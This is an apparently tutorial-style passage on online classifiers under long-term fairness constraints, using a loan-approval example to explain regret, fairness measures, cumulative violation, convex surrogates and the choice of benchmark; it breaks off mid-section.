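# Online classification under long-term fairness constraints: how accuracy is traded against cumulative unfairness

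## Online classification, fairness measures and regret

An online classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes as they arrive and adjusts its rule as it learns how earlier cases turned out. Spam filters work this way, and so can systems that screen loan or job applications. When the cases are people, the operator may also have to keep the classifier from favouring one demographic group over another. This requirement can apply to each decision step separately. A long-term fairness constraint instead limits the total unfairness over the whole run, so the classifier may favour a group at some steps as long as the total stays small. Researchers study how much such constraints reduce accuracy, and which algorithms can keep both errors and unfairness low without knowing which cases will come next.

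The example throughout is a lender who approves or rejects loan applications. Each applicant belongs to group A or group B and has a true label, which is positive if the applicant would repay and negative if they would default.

### One round of lending

The lender works in rounds t = 1, 2, …, T, where the horizon T is the total number of rounds. Each round runs as follows.

1. An applicant, or a day's batch of applicants, arrives with features such as income and credit history.
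2. The classifier gives each applicant a score, for instance an estimated probability of repayment, and turns the score into a decision, usually by approving everyone above a threshold.
3. The true label arrives and fixes the loss. Under the simplest loss, the 0/1 loss, a wrong decision costs 1 and a right one costs 0.
4. The classifier updates its parameters before the next round.

Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, uses nearly these steps to define online linear classification, in which the score is a weighted sum of the features. The lender has no separate training phase and cannot run the same stream of applicants twice to find the best settings. Shalev-Shwartz (2011), in *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization*, allows the sequence of applicants to be random, fixed in advance, or chosen by an adversary who watches the classifier and reacts to it.

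Step 3 is optimistic for a lender, because a lender sees repayment only for the applicants it approves (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026, *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*). For now, we assume that the learner sees every label.

### Regret

A raw count of mistakes says little about a classifier, because some streams of applicants are much harder to judge than others. Regret corrects for this. It is the classifier's total loss minus the total loss of a benchmark, which in the basic version is the best single rule that the lender could have picked with hindsight and used in every round:

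Regret(T) = (sum of the classifier's losses over T rounds) − (smallest sum of losses that any one fixed rule achieves on the same rounds)

Take four rounds with one applicant each, and suppose that the fixed rules are income thresholds.

| Round | Income (thousands) | Outcome | Lender's decision | Lender's loss | Loss of "approve from 35 up" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | defaults | approve | 1 | 0 |
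| 2 | 50 | repays | approve | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 40 | repays | reject | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 45 | defaults | reject | 0 | 1 |

The lender makes two mistakes and the threshold of 35 makes one. No threshold makes fewer, since the applicant with an income of 40 repays and the one with 45 defaults. Regret is therefore 2 − 1 = 1, or 0.25 per round.

A regret bound is useful when it is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. If regret is √T, it is 10 after 100 rounds, 100 after 10,000 and 1,000 after a million, so the average per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001. If regret is T/10, the average stays at 0.1, and the lender keeps making one more error per ten applicants than the classifier it is compared with. Loans take months to repay, and this delay in feedback increases regret, but regret can still be sublinear. Orabona shows that when feedback comes τ rounds late,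 the best achievable regret is of order √(τT), which is sublinear for a fixed delay.

A learner with low regret can still make many mistakes, because regret measures its performance relative to a benchmark. If the best threshold, used as the benchmark, misjudges 20% of applicants, a lender with sublinear regret can misjudge about 20% too. The benchmark may also change from round to round or have to satisfy the fairness requirement itself.

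### Three ways to compare two groups

Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in both groups. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed two alternatives that use the true label. Equal opportunity requires the same approval rate in both groups among applicants who would repay. Equalized odds also requires the same approval rate among applicants who would default.

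These fairness measures can disagree sharply. Suppose 100 people apply from each group, and 60 in group A and 30 in group B would repay. One lender has perfect foresight and approves exactly those 90 people. A second lender knows group A well and approves 40 applicants there who would repay, but it knows nothing about group B and approves 40 people at random, of whom 12 on average would repay.

| Measure | Rates that must match | Perfect lender, A and B | Second lender, A and B |
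|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | approvals among all applicants | 60% and 30% | 40% and 40% |
| Equal opportunity | approvals among those who would repay | 100% and 100% | 67% and 40% |
| Equalized odds | the row above, plus approvals among those who would default | 100% and 100%; 0% and 0% | 67% and 40%; 0% and 40% |

The second lender satisfies demographic parity even though it treats creditworthy people in group B much worse than those in group A, while the perfect lender violates it. Hardt and colleagues raise both objections, and they prefer their own measures partly because a perfectly accurate classifier always satisfies them. With these numbers, a lender that approves both groups at the same rate makes at least 30 mistakes among the 200 applicants. If it approves 45% of each group, for example, it turns away at least 15 people in group A who would repay and approves at least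 15 in group B who would default.

Demographic parity still has the practical advantage that the lender can compute it from its own decisions, as Valdrighi and colleagues note. The other two measures need labels, so a lender that cannot find out which rejected applicants would have repaid may be able to measure only demographic parity directly.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) formalised individual fairness, which compares people instead of groups. The more alike two applicants are on an agreed measure of similarity, the closer their chances of approval must be.

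### Scores and convex losses in place of yes and no

Most of the theory does not use plain yes/no decisions, because they can make sublinear regret impossible. Shalev-Shwartz gives the argument, which he credits to Thomas Cover. It compares a lender with only two fixed rules, "approve everyone" and "reject everyone". An adversary waits for each decision and then supplies the label that makes it wrong, so the lender makes T mistakes in T rounds. One of the two fixed rules agrees with at least half the labels, so it makes at most T/2 mistakes. The lender's regret is therefore at least T/2, whatever algorithm it uses.

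Randomised decisions avoid this problem. The lender chooses a probability of approval p and flips a weighted coin, and the adversary must fix the label y before seeing the result. With labels written as 0 and 1, the expected loss is |p − y|, and one algorithm has expected regret of at most √(0.5 · ln N · T) against N fixed rules over T rounds. For two rules and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 59, whereas Cover's adversary forces a regret of 5,000 on a lender who cannot randomise.

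The second difficulty is computational. As a function of the classifier's parameters, the 0/1 loss is flat almost everywhere and jumps where a decision flips, so its slope gives no hint of which way to move. Analyses therefore prefer convex losses. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Its tangent then lies below it everywhere, which gives, for the current parameters x and any benchmark u,

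loss(x) − loss(u) ≤ slope at x · (x − u).

The left side is one round's contribution to regret. An algorithm that uses only the slope in each round can therefore limit regret against every u at once, including the best one, which is known only at the end.

A common choice is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·m), where m is the linear score and y is now +1 for repayment and −1 for default. For an applicant who repays, a score of 2 gives a loss of 0, a score of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.5 even though the decision is right, and a score of −1 gives a loss of 2. The hinge loss never falls below the 0/1 loss, so a cumulative hinge loss of 50 means at most 50 mistakes. A bound on hinge-loss regret does not give the same bound on regret in mistakes, because the benchmark may have a large hinge loss and few actual mistakes. Orabona therefore describes a comparison between the algorithm's mistakes and the benchmark's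 hinge loss as a weaker guarantee than true regret. The randomised linear classifier in the same book has regret of at most √(2T)/2 in expected mistakes, but only against benchmarks with small weights, and the best of those may be a poor classifier.

Fairness measures have the same jumps, because an approval rate is calculated from yes/no decisions. The usual remedy is to compare average scores instead. Du, Muthirayan and colleagues (2024) do this in *Long-term Fairness For Real-time Decision Making* for a logistic classifier, which outputs a probability of repayment. Their constraint function g_t, which measures a decision rule's unfairness in round t, is the mean predicted probability in one group minus the mean in the other.

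A small gap in average scores can become a large gap in decisions when the lender applies a threshold. Suppose every applicant in group A scores 0.55 and every applicant in group B scores 0.45. The average scores differ by only 0.10, but a threshold of 0.5 approves all of group A and nobody in group B, the largest gap possible. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, warn that a small value of a convex substitute need not mean a small gap in decisions. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) reports that this discrepancy tends to be larger for substitutes without an upper limit, including the linear score.

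The discrepancy shrinks when scores are close to 0 or 1. If every score is within γ of 0 or 1, rounding the scores to decisions shifts each group's average by at most γ, so the gap in decisions exceeds the gap in scores by at most 2γ. Khatti and colleagues state this bound as γ, but in the example above γ is 0.45 and the gap grows from 0.10 in scores to 1 in decisions, an increase of 2γ. If the lender instead approves each applicant with probability equal to their score, the expected gap in approval rates exactly equals the gap in average scores, though two identical applicants may get different decisions by chance.

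Convexity is also harder to arrange for a fairness gap than for a loss, because the gap has to stay small in both directions. If the gap A minus B is convex but not linear, then B minus A is concave, so one of the two limits is not convex. *Fairness-aware Classification* (2018) uses a convex substitute for one limit and a concave one for the other. Linear scores avoid the problem because a linear function and its negative are both convex. Logistic scores are not linear, so theorems that assume convex constraints, including Du and colleagues', do not strictly cover a logistic classifier with that g_t.

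### Every round, or the sum over rounds

Du and colleagues describe a day on which all the applicants from one group are qualified and none from the other are. Suppose ten people apply for loans from each group that day, and everyone in group A would repay while everyone in group B would default. A lender who must satisfy demographic parity that day approves the same number k from each group. The lender then wrongly rejects 10 − k applicants from group A and wrongly approves k from group B, making ten mistakes whatever k is. Equal opportunity is undefined that day because nobody in group B would repay. If each round brings a single applicant, there are no two rates to compare within a round under any of these measures.

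Suppose instead that the requirement applies to the sum of the daily gaps. On Monday, the lender correctly approves everyone in group A and nobody in group B, which gives a gap of +1. If the correct decisions on Tuesday are the reverse, they give a gap of −1, and the sum returns to zero without the lender making a mistake on either day. Whether Tuesday's gap may cancel Monday's depends on how the total violation is defined. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) distinguishes a total in which rounds can offset each other from a hard total in which they cannot.

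The lender makes fewer mistakes under the long-term rule only because Tuesday differs from Monday. If every day were like Monday, the sum would rise by 1 a day, and the lender could stop the rise only by making ten mistakes a day, as many as under the daily rule.

A daily limit that tolerates some unfairness can let it accumulate. If the limit allows a gap of up to five percentage points, a lender can favour group A by four points every day without breaking it. Over 1,000 days, these daily gaps of 0.04 add up to 40. Du and colleagues make this objection to relaxed per-round constraints. Such a steady gap would count as a failure under a long-term constraint.

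Long-term constraints predate their use in fairness. *Trading Regret for Efficiency* (Mahdavi, Jin and Yang, 2011) used them to avoid the heavy computation of forcing the parameters back into a complicated permitted set after every round. It let single rounds break the constraints and required only that each constraint function, summed over all T rounds, be at most zero. Those constraints were fixed and known in advance, whereas the lender's constraint changes with every batch of applicants, and the lender learns what it was only after deciding.

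### Loss, regret and cumulative violation

Anyone running or judging such a classifier needs to track the total loss, the regret, and the cumulative violation, which is the constraint function summed over the rounds, because any one of them can mislead on its own. In the earlier example of 200 applicants, 60 in group A and 30 in group B would repay. Suppose the same mix arrives every day, and the benchmark is a rule that satisfies demographic parity with the minimum of 30 mistakes a day. A lender who rejects everyone has no violation but makes 90 mistakes a day, so regret grows by 60 a day. A lender with perfect foresight makes no mistakes and has a regret of −30 a day, but the gap in approval rates adds 0.3 to the violation every day, which reaches 300 after 1,000 days. For this reason, *Fairness-Aware Online Meta-learning* (2021) requires both regret and summed fairness violation to grow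 sublinearly.

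## Writing a fairness requirement as a sum over rounds

To add up unfairness over a whole run, the lender needs a number for each round, even when a round has only one applicant and so no rates to compare.

### Demographic parity for single applicants and for batches

The usual solution is to weight each score by how rare the applicant's group is. Let γ_A and γ_B now stand for the two groups' shares of all applicants. The constraint function is

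g_t = score × (1{applicant in A}/γ_A − 1{applicant in B}/γ_B),

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. If 30% of applicants come from group A, an applicant from A with a score of 0.6 adds 0.6/0.3 = 2 to the sum. An applicant from B with the same score subtracts 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. Neither figure means much alone. Over T rounds, though, about 0.3T applicants come from A, so their contributions add up to roughly T times A's mean score. The same holds for B, and the sum divided by T is therefore close to the gap in mean scores. With decisions of 1 and 0 in place of scores, it is close to the gap in approval rates.

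*A Unified Approach to Fair Online Learning via Blackwell Approachability* (Chzhen, Giraud and Stoltz, 2021) uses this weighting. Its learner can decide without knowing an applicant's group, as long as the group is revealed afterwards, but the weights must use the correct group shares. Suppose the lender assumes that group A makes up 30% of applicants when the true figure is 33%, and gives everyone a score of 0.4. Each round then adds 0.4 × (0.33/0.30 − 0.67/0.70) ≈ 0.057 on average, so after 10,000 rounds the total is about 570 even though the lender has treated everyone alike. The paper therefore also covers a learner that estimates the shares as it goes.

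Small groups cause a different problem, because dividing by a share of 1% multiplies a single round's term by 100. Chzhen, Giraud and colleagues (2023) avoid the division in *Small Total-Cost Constraints in Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks, with Application to Fairness*. They study a decision maker who spends money on people and wants average spending to be similar across groups. For each group, they sum cost × (1{person in group} − γ), where γ is the group's share, and they also multiply the permitted tolerance by γ. Each term stays between −1 and 1 however small the group is, and the formula works for any number of groups.

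When applicants come in batches, the lender can set g_t to Du and colleagues' gap in mean scores. This version needs no shares, but it is undefined for a batch with nobody from one of the groups. The lender must then skip the batch or return to the weighted formula.

Both versions can be positive or negative, and demographic parity rules out a gap in either direction. Du and colleagues therefore constrain both the sum of g_t and the sum of −g_t. If neither sum may exceed zero, both must equal zero.

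Ratio rules can be written the same way. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment law, one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other's. Khatti and colleagues write this as 0.8 × rate_A − rate_B ≤ 0, along with the same inequality with the groups swapped. On a day when the lender approves 50% of group A and 42% of group B, the left side is −0.02, so the lender has slack. With rates of 50% and 36%, it is +0.04, a violation that two days like the first would cancel in a sum.

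### Equal opportunity needs labels and counts of positives

*Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) describes the step from demographic parity to equal opportunity as conditioning on the positive label. In the lender's formula, this means

g_t = score × 1{applicant would repay} × (1{applicant in A}/π_A − 1{applicant in B}/π_B),

where π_A is the fraction of all applicants who both belong to A and would repay. If 30% of applicants come from A and 60% of them would repay, π_A is 0.18. If 30% of the applicants from B would repay, π_B is 0.21.

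Besides the labels, the lender now has to know or estimate how many people in each group would repay. Batches also shrink. A batch of ten applicants from B includes an average of three who would repay, and about one such batch in 35 includes none, which leaves the gap undefined.

Some fairness measures do not fit this form. Predictive parity, for example, requires approved applicants to repay at the same rate in both groups. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) explains that a constraint can be linear in the decisions if it conditions on something the classifier does not influence, such as group membership or the true label. Predictive parity conditions on approval, so its denominators change whenever the classifier changes, and the lender has no fixed weights to replace 1/π_A and 1/π_B.

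### Signed and hard totals

Suppose the gap is +0.2 in half the rounds and −0.2 in the other half. The total after 1,000 rounds depends on what the lender adds up.

| Quantity summed over rounds | Total after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|
| The gap with its sign (signed violation) | 0 |
| Only the gaps in favour of A (hard violation, one direction) | 100 |
| The absolute gap (hard violation, both directions) | 200 |
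| The squared gap | 40 |

The signed total stays at zero for any number of rounds, while the hard violation of the absolute gap is 0.2T. Yi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization*, object to signed totals because a learner can break the constraint in many rounds and offset this by satisfying it by a large margin in others. In their view, guarantees about signed totals suit only constraints that are cumulative by nature. They also find that the sum of squared violations is a weaker measure than hard violation when the constraint functions are bounded. For example, a gap of 0.01 in each of 10,000 rounds gives a hard total of 100 but a squared total of 1.

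A bound on hard violation also bounds signed violation, but the reverse does not hold. Both kinds of bound are in current use, and *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (2026) surveys recent guarantees for each.

Rounds can still cancel each other when g_t contains an absolute value. *Fairness-Aware Online Meta-learning* uses a constraint of the form |gap| − ε, where ε is a tolerance, and sums it over rounds, including negative values. A gap in favour of A can no longer cancel a gap in favour of B, but with ε = 0.1, a round with no gap still offsets a round with a gap of 0.2.

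Small tolerated gaps can add up. In a test on the Adult dataset, which labels US adults by whether they earn more than $50,000, Du and colleagues compared their long-term algorithm, LoTFair, with a method that had to keep the gap within 0.04 in every round. Over 300 rounds, that limit permits a total of 12, whereas LoTFair's signed total eventually oscillated around 3. Their paper writes the per-round limit as "squared gap at most κ" and gives the permitted total as growing like κT, which would be only 0.48 here. But limiting the squared gap to κ limits the gap itself to √κ, so the total can reach √κ · T, which is 12.

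If the lender measures hard violation only above the tolerance, a steady gap of 0.04 counts as zero. This steady favouritism does show up in the signed total, but the alternating gaps of +0.2 and −0.2 cancel out there, so someone worried about both needs both totals.

### Averaging days or pooling people

A lender can have no gap on any day and still approve one group almost three times as often as the other.

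| | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 8 of 10 (80%) | 72 of 90 (80%) | 0 |
| Day 2 | 18 of 90 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 0 |
| Both days pooled | 26 of 100 (26%) | 74 of 100 (74%) | −0.48 |

The signed and hard violations of the daily gap are both zero. A gap appears only when the lender pools the applicants across the two days, because most people from A applied on the strict day and most people from B applied on the generous one.

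The batch formula from the start of this section averages the gap over days, while the single-applicant formula pools the applicants from all days. With group shares of one half each, the single-applicant formula gives an average of −1.28 per applicant on day 1 and +0.32 on day 2, and the mean of these is the pooled gap of −0.48. The two formulas agree if the group shares are the same every day and the batches are equally large. They also agree in the long run if applicants come independently from one fixed population, as Chzhen and colleagues (2021) assume, and the batches are all the same size and large enough to include both groups.

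When the mix of applicants changes, the lender has to choose whether to average over days. Averaging makes sense if something outside the lender's control, such as a shortage of funds, made day 2 strict, since people who applied on the same day had the same chance of approval. It is a poor choice if the lender decides when to be strict, because the lender could tighten its standards whenever many people from A apply and never record a gap. Averaging also gives people unequal weight, since each applicant from A counts for a tenth of the group's rate on day 1 and a ninetieth on day 2.

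### The gap that chance alone produces

A lottery that ignores group membership is as fair as a procedure can be by the standard of demographic parity, yet it rarely approves exactly the same fraction of both groups. Suppose it approves each applicant with probability p. Among n_A applicants from A, the approval rate has variance p(1 − p)/n_A. The two groups' draws are independent, so the variances add up:

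variance of the gap = p(1 − p) × (1/n_A + 1/n_B).

With 10,000 applicants split 30/70 and p = 0.4, the variance is 0.24 × (1/3,000 + 1/7,000) ≈ 0.000114, and the standard deviation is about 0.011. If the shares stay fixed, both group sizes grow in proportion to T, the number of applicants, and the standard deviation shrinks like 1/√T. The corresponding sum over rounds is T times the gap, so it grows like √T and is typically around 107 after 10,000 applicants.

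Chzhen and colleagues (2023) conclude that a tolerance on the average gap should be at least of order 1/√T. A lender that demanded a gap below 0.01 from these 10,000 decisions would judge the fair lottery unfair about 35% of the time. The same reasoning suggests that when cumulative violation is guaranteed to grow no faster than √T, it is, up to a constant factor, no larger than chance alone would produce.

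Three things raise the floor:

- **Unequal groups.** In the Bank Marketing dataset, a common test set for fair classifiers, one age group is about 20 times as large as the other. With that ratio, the lottery's standard deviation for 10,000 applicants is 0.023.
- **Conditioning on repayment.** With the repayment rates used above, only 1,800 of the 3,000 people in A and 2,100 of the 7,000 in B count towards equal opportunity, and the standard deviation is 0.016.
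- **Small batches combined with a hard total.** With 100 applicants a day, the lottery's daily gap has a standard deviation of 0.107 and an average absolute size of about 0.085. After 100 days the hard total is about 8.5 and still rising steadily, while the signed total is typically around 1. A hard total of yes/no decisions therefore needs a tolerance, or else the lender should compute it from approval probabilities, which are 0.4 for everyone in the lottery.

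*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* derives a limit of ¼(1/n_A + 1/n_B) on the variance, using the fact that p(1 − p) is never more than ¼. The same appendix also states a bound that depends only on the total number of people. For 10,000 people, it would put the measured gap within 0.014 of the true one with 95% probability. This bound fails for the lottery, where the gap exceeds 0.014 by chance about one time in five. Redoing the calculation with separate group sizes gives 0.030. The paper is still right to warn that a measured gap of zero does not prove that the true gap is zero.

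### Why the gap of a logistic classifier is not convex

Guarantees for online algorithms usually assume convex constraint functions, but the absolute gap need not be convex in the classifier's parameters. If it were, averaging the parameters of two fair rules would always give another fair rule. A small example shows that the averaged rule can be far from fair.

Suppose the lender records income and credit history as +1 for good and −1 for poor. Half of group A has a good income and a poor history, and the other half has the reverse. Half of group B is good on both and half is poor on both. A logistic classifier computes a linear score z and converts it to the probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

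| Rule | Linear score z | Mean probability in A | Mean probability in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | 4 × income − 2 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| History only | 4 × history − 2 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Average of the two | 2 × income + 2 × history − 2 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

The first two rules have no gap, but averaging their parameters produces a rule that favours only people who are good on both measures, and nobody in group A is. This happens because the logistic curve is S-shaped, bending upwards for negative z and downwards for positive z. A difference between averages of such curves can bend either way. An algorithm can still follow the slope of this gap, but the slope at one point no longer bounds the gap further away, so proofs that rely on such a bound do not apply.

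*On the Nonconvexity of Push-Forward Constraints and Its Consequences in Machine Learning* (2024) proves a more general result for a stricter form of parity, in which the whole distribution of scores must match across groups. No group-fair learning problem can be designed to be convex for every possible dataset, even with linear predictors. The table also illustrates this. Under each of the first two rules, z is 2 for half of each group and −6 for the other half, but under the averaged rule it is −2 for everyone in A.

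If the lender flips a coin for each applicant to choose between the income rule and the history rule, both groups keep a mean approval probability of 0.44. Mixing decisions preserves demographic parity because approval rates are linear in the probabilities of approval, so demographic parity itself does not cause the problem. A learner that picks at random from a fixed list of rules, and adjusts only the probability of picking each one, therefore has a linear constraint, but its performance is limited by the rules on the list.

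### What linear proxies give up

The common way to restore convexity is to compare the groups' mean z instead of their mean probability. The gap then equals the classifier's weights multiplied by the difference between the two groups' average features. *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) derives this constraint and points out that the decision threshold drops out of it, so whether a set of weights satisfies the constraint doesn't depend on the cut-off the lender later applies.

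In the example above, income and history both average zero in each group, so the linear gap is zero for every choice of weights. The averaged rule therefore passes the test, but with a probability cut-off of 0.5 it approves half of group B and nobody in group A.

Extreme scores can hide a gap in the same way. Suppose nine of ten people in group A have z = −1 and the tenth has z = 9, while group B has five people at +1 and five at −1. Both means are zero, but the approval rates are 10% and 50%. Extreme scores are common enough to matter. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* reports that 7.6% of the points in Adult and 5.1% in COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending by criminal defendants, lay unusually far from the decision boundary, almost all on the positive side. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and Von Luxburg, 2020) found that models could satisfy many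 of the relaxed constraints then in use and still be surprisingly unfair.

Many papers write the linear proxy as a covariance between group membership and z, which changes its scale. Khatti and colleagues show that, with the groups coded 0 and 1, the covariance equals the gap in mean z multiplied by γ_A × γ_B. For a 30/70 split, this product is 0.21, so a covariance limit of 0.01 permits a gap of 0.048. For a 5/95 split, the same limit permits a gap of 0.21. *Fairness-Aware Online Meta-learning* divides the covariance by γ_A × γ_B, which makes its tolerance comparable across datasets.

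A steeper S-curve tracks decisions much better. Khatti and colleagues trained classifiers on Adult and on law-school data under limits on the ratio of approval rates. The ordinary logistic curve left the actual ratios well short of the limits, but multiplying its input by 50 brought them close. The experiments were offline, with repeated passes over fixed data. The steep curve is also no more convex than the ordinary one, and it is nearly flat away from the threshold, so a gradient method has little slope to follow there.

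An online lender therefore has to choose between a proxy that the convex theory covers and a measure closer to what applicants experience. With a linear proxy, sublinear violation concerns only average z, so the lender has to track the gap in actual approvals separately.

### Whether later favour can make up for earlier harm

A signed total treats the members of a group as interchangeable. But a creditworthy applicant from group B who is turned away in January gains nothing when the lender is lenient with other people from group B in June. If the lender instead brings the sum back to zero by being stricter with group A, some applicants from group A who would have repaid are denied loans because of a mistake that had nothing to do with them.

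The objection is weaker when the same participants return each round, whereas most loan applicants get one decision. Du and colleagues also apply their method to a local electricity market in which the same 14 grid nodes trade in every round. A node that goes short in one hour can receive more in the next, so the sum measures something each node accumulates.

For loans, the best defense of cancellation is the earlier example from Du and colleagues of a day on which only one group's applicants are qualified, so correct decisions create a large gap without wronging anyone. This defense works only when the gaps come from correct decisions about a changing mix of applicants, and gaps that come from errors can produce the same demographic parity total. The defense fails for equal opportunity, because a gap in that measure always means that the lender has turned away creditworthy people in at least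 one group.

How much the lender must later favour group B also depends on the exact requirement. Suppose a classifier favours group A by 0.2 in each of its first 1,000 rounds, while it is still learning, and treats the groups equally from then on. The signed total stays at 200, but the average gap falls to 0.02 after 10,000 rounds and 0.002 after 100,000, so the lender meets a sublinear requirement without ever favouring group B. If the sum had to return to exactly zero, the lender would have to favour group B, for instance by 0.02 in each of the next 10,000 rounds. Du and colleagues state their goal in both forms, but the sublinear one is enough to rule out lasting bias and doesn't require the lender to treat anyone unfairly later.

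Neither form limits how unfair a single round can be. For the electricity market, Du and colleagues add a loose cap on each round's gap to prevent very unfair outcomes, and a lender could do the same. The cap must allow for gaps that arise by chance. With 100 applicants a day split 30/70 between two groups, the fair lottery would still exceed a cap of 0.2 on the gap in approval rates on about 6% of days.

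## Choosing a benchmark the classifier can match

A lender can learn little from a regret bound without knowing the benchmark. Two fair benchmarks can differ by thousands of mistakes on the same applicants if one must be fair every day and the other only over the whole run.

An example run lasts 1,000 days. Each day brings ten applicants from group A and ten from group B, and ten of the twenty would repay. The ten who would repay all belong to group A on 500 "A days" and to group B on 200 "B days". On the other 300 days, which are balanced, five belong to each group. The order repeats every ten days, with six A days, two B days and two balanced days per cycle in the first half of the run. In the second half, two of the six A days in each cycle become balanced.

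Suppose, for simplicity, that the lender can tell which applicants would repay and rejects those who wouldn't. It chooses only x, the fraction of creditworthy applicants it approves. It makes 10(1 − x) mistakes a day, and the gap in approval rates is x on A days, −x on B days and 0 on balanced days. The average gap must stay between −0.1 and 0.1.

### Five benchmarks on one run

| Benchmark | Best x | Mistakes | Regret of a lender with 7,000 mistakes |
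|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, fair every day | 0.1 | 9,000 | −2,000 |
| Fixed rule, fair over any ten days in a row | 0.25 | 7,500 | −500 |
| Fixed rule, fair over the whole run | 0.33 | 6,667 | 333 |
| Rule that changes daily, fair every day | 0.1 on A and B days, 1 on balanced days | 6,300 | 700 |
| Rule that changes daily, fair over the whole run | 0.6 on A days, 1 on other days | 2,000 | 5,000 |

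In the first half, the gaps over ten days add up to 4x. Their sum can be at most 1, so x can be at most 0.25. Over the whole run, the gaps add up to 300x and the limit is 100, so x can be as large as one third. The rule in the last row adds 300 on A days and subtracts 200 on B days, for a total of 100.

The order of the middle rows can change. For example, if A days and B days alternated, a fixed rule that is fair over the whole run would make no mistakes, while a rule that changes daily and is fair every day would make 9,000.

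Most recent work compares the classifier with the best fixed rule that is fair in every round. Sarkar and Sinha (2025), in *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, define regret against the best fixed choice that satisfies g_t ≤ 0 in every round, and call this a weaker benchmark. *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (2025) calls the same benchmark more stringent. Both descriptions are right, because a benchmark held to stricter limits is easier for the learner to match.

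If the constraint function never changes, as in the work of Mahdavi and colleagues, its sum over T rounds is T times its value in one round, and the three fixed benchmarks are the same.

Guarantees against a rule that changes every round need strong assumptions. One bound, from Chen and colleagues (2017), is sublinear only if the best rule and the constraints each move by less than order T^(2/3) in total, according to the survey in Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues (2022), *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints*. In the fourth row of the table, x jumps between 0.1 and 1 at least twice in every ten days, so its total movement grows in proportion to T, too fast for this bound to be sublinear. Du and colleagues state the lender's problem as in the last row, seeking the sequence of rules with the smallest total loss among all sequences whose gaps sum to zero.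 They then derive their algorithm from a version that requires a zero gap in every round, which is closer to the fourth row.

### Why a learner cannot match the best rule that is fair in total

Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, proved that in general no learner can guarantee both sublinear violation and sublinear regret against the fixed rule that is fair over the whole run. That rule seems the natural benchmark for a long-term constraint because it has to meet the same requirement as the lender.

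The lending example shows why. Suppose the gaps must now sum to zero, and the first T/2 days are all A days. The second half can go one of two ways. Let m be the lender's average x in the first half.

| Second half | Best fixed rule with a total gap of zero | Its mistakes | What happens to the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| All B days | x = 1 | 0 | regret of at least 5(1 − m)T |
| All balanced days | x = 0 | 10T | violation of mT/2 |

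The first half is the same in both cases, so the lender has to set m without knowing which case it is in. If m is at least 1/2, a balanced second half leaves a violation of at least T/4, because no x on a balanced day produces a gap that could cancel the earlier ones. If m is below 1/2, a second half of B days leaves a regret of more than 2.5T. Over 1,000 days, the lender risks a violation of at least 250 or a regret of more than 2,500. Seeing each day's applicants before choosing x would not help the lender.

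Mannor and colleagues use an abstract game with the same structure. The learner chooses between two actions and must keep its average penalty at or below zero. Action 1 always earns a reward of 1, but its penalty is +1 or −1, depending on the opponent's move. Action 2 earns 0 or −1 and always has a penalty of −1.

1. It makes the move that penalises action 1 for as long as the learner has used action 1 in more than three quarters of all rounds so far. A learner who never drops below that share ends up with an average penalty above 1/2.
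2. Once the share has fallen to three quarters, the opponent makes the harmless move for as many rounds as the first step lasted, and then starts again.

At the end of each cycle, the opponent has made both moves equally often, so "always action 1" has a total penalty of zero and a reward of 1 per round. The learner has used action 1 in at most seven eighths of the rounds, so its regret is at least T/8.

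The theorem still allows success in some problems. The lending example depends on the lender being unable to favour group B on a balanced day. Suppose it could approve everyone in B and nobody in A on those days. It could then start with x = 1 and cancel the whole gap in the second half with ten mistakes a day, or 5T in total. A fixed rule that can set separate approval rates for creditworthy and other applicants in each group also makes at least 5T mistakes on that run, so the lender would have no regret. Mannor and colleagues likewise point out that a different limit on the penalty can make the benchmark in their game attainable.

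They also show that a learner can always match the convex hull of the best reward in hindsight, taken as a function of how often the opponent makes each move. The convex hull is the largest convex function that never rises above the original, and with a single constraint no higher target is attainable. In their game, when the opponent makes both moves equally often, the best fixed rule earns 1 per round and the convex hull is 0.5. For the lender with a required sum of zero, the convex hull guarantees no better than ten mistakes a day, the same as under strict daily fairness. This is because the hull's value for a run that is half A days and half B days is at most the average of its values for a run of only A days and a run of only B days, and on each of those the only fair choice is x = 0.

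### What fairness in every round demands of the benchmark

After the impossibility result, many researchers turned to the benchmark that satisfies the constraint in every round. Several algorithms, including Sarkar and Sinha's, now achieve regret of order √t against it after t rounds. But for a fairness constraint, this benchmark can be a very poor classifier.

The problem is worst when applicants arrive one at a time. In the formula from Chzhen and colleagues, an applicant contributes their score divided by their group's share. Suppose group A makes up 30% of applicants and the tolerance is 0.05. For an applicant from A, the rule must satisfy score/0.3 ≤ 0.05, so the score can be at most 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015. For an applicant from B, the limit in the other direction caps the score at 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035. A fixed rule must respect these limits for every applicant, however creditworthy, and if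 the tolerance is zero, it must give everyone a score of zero.

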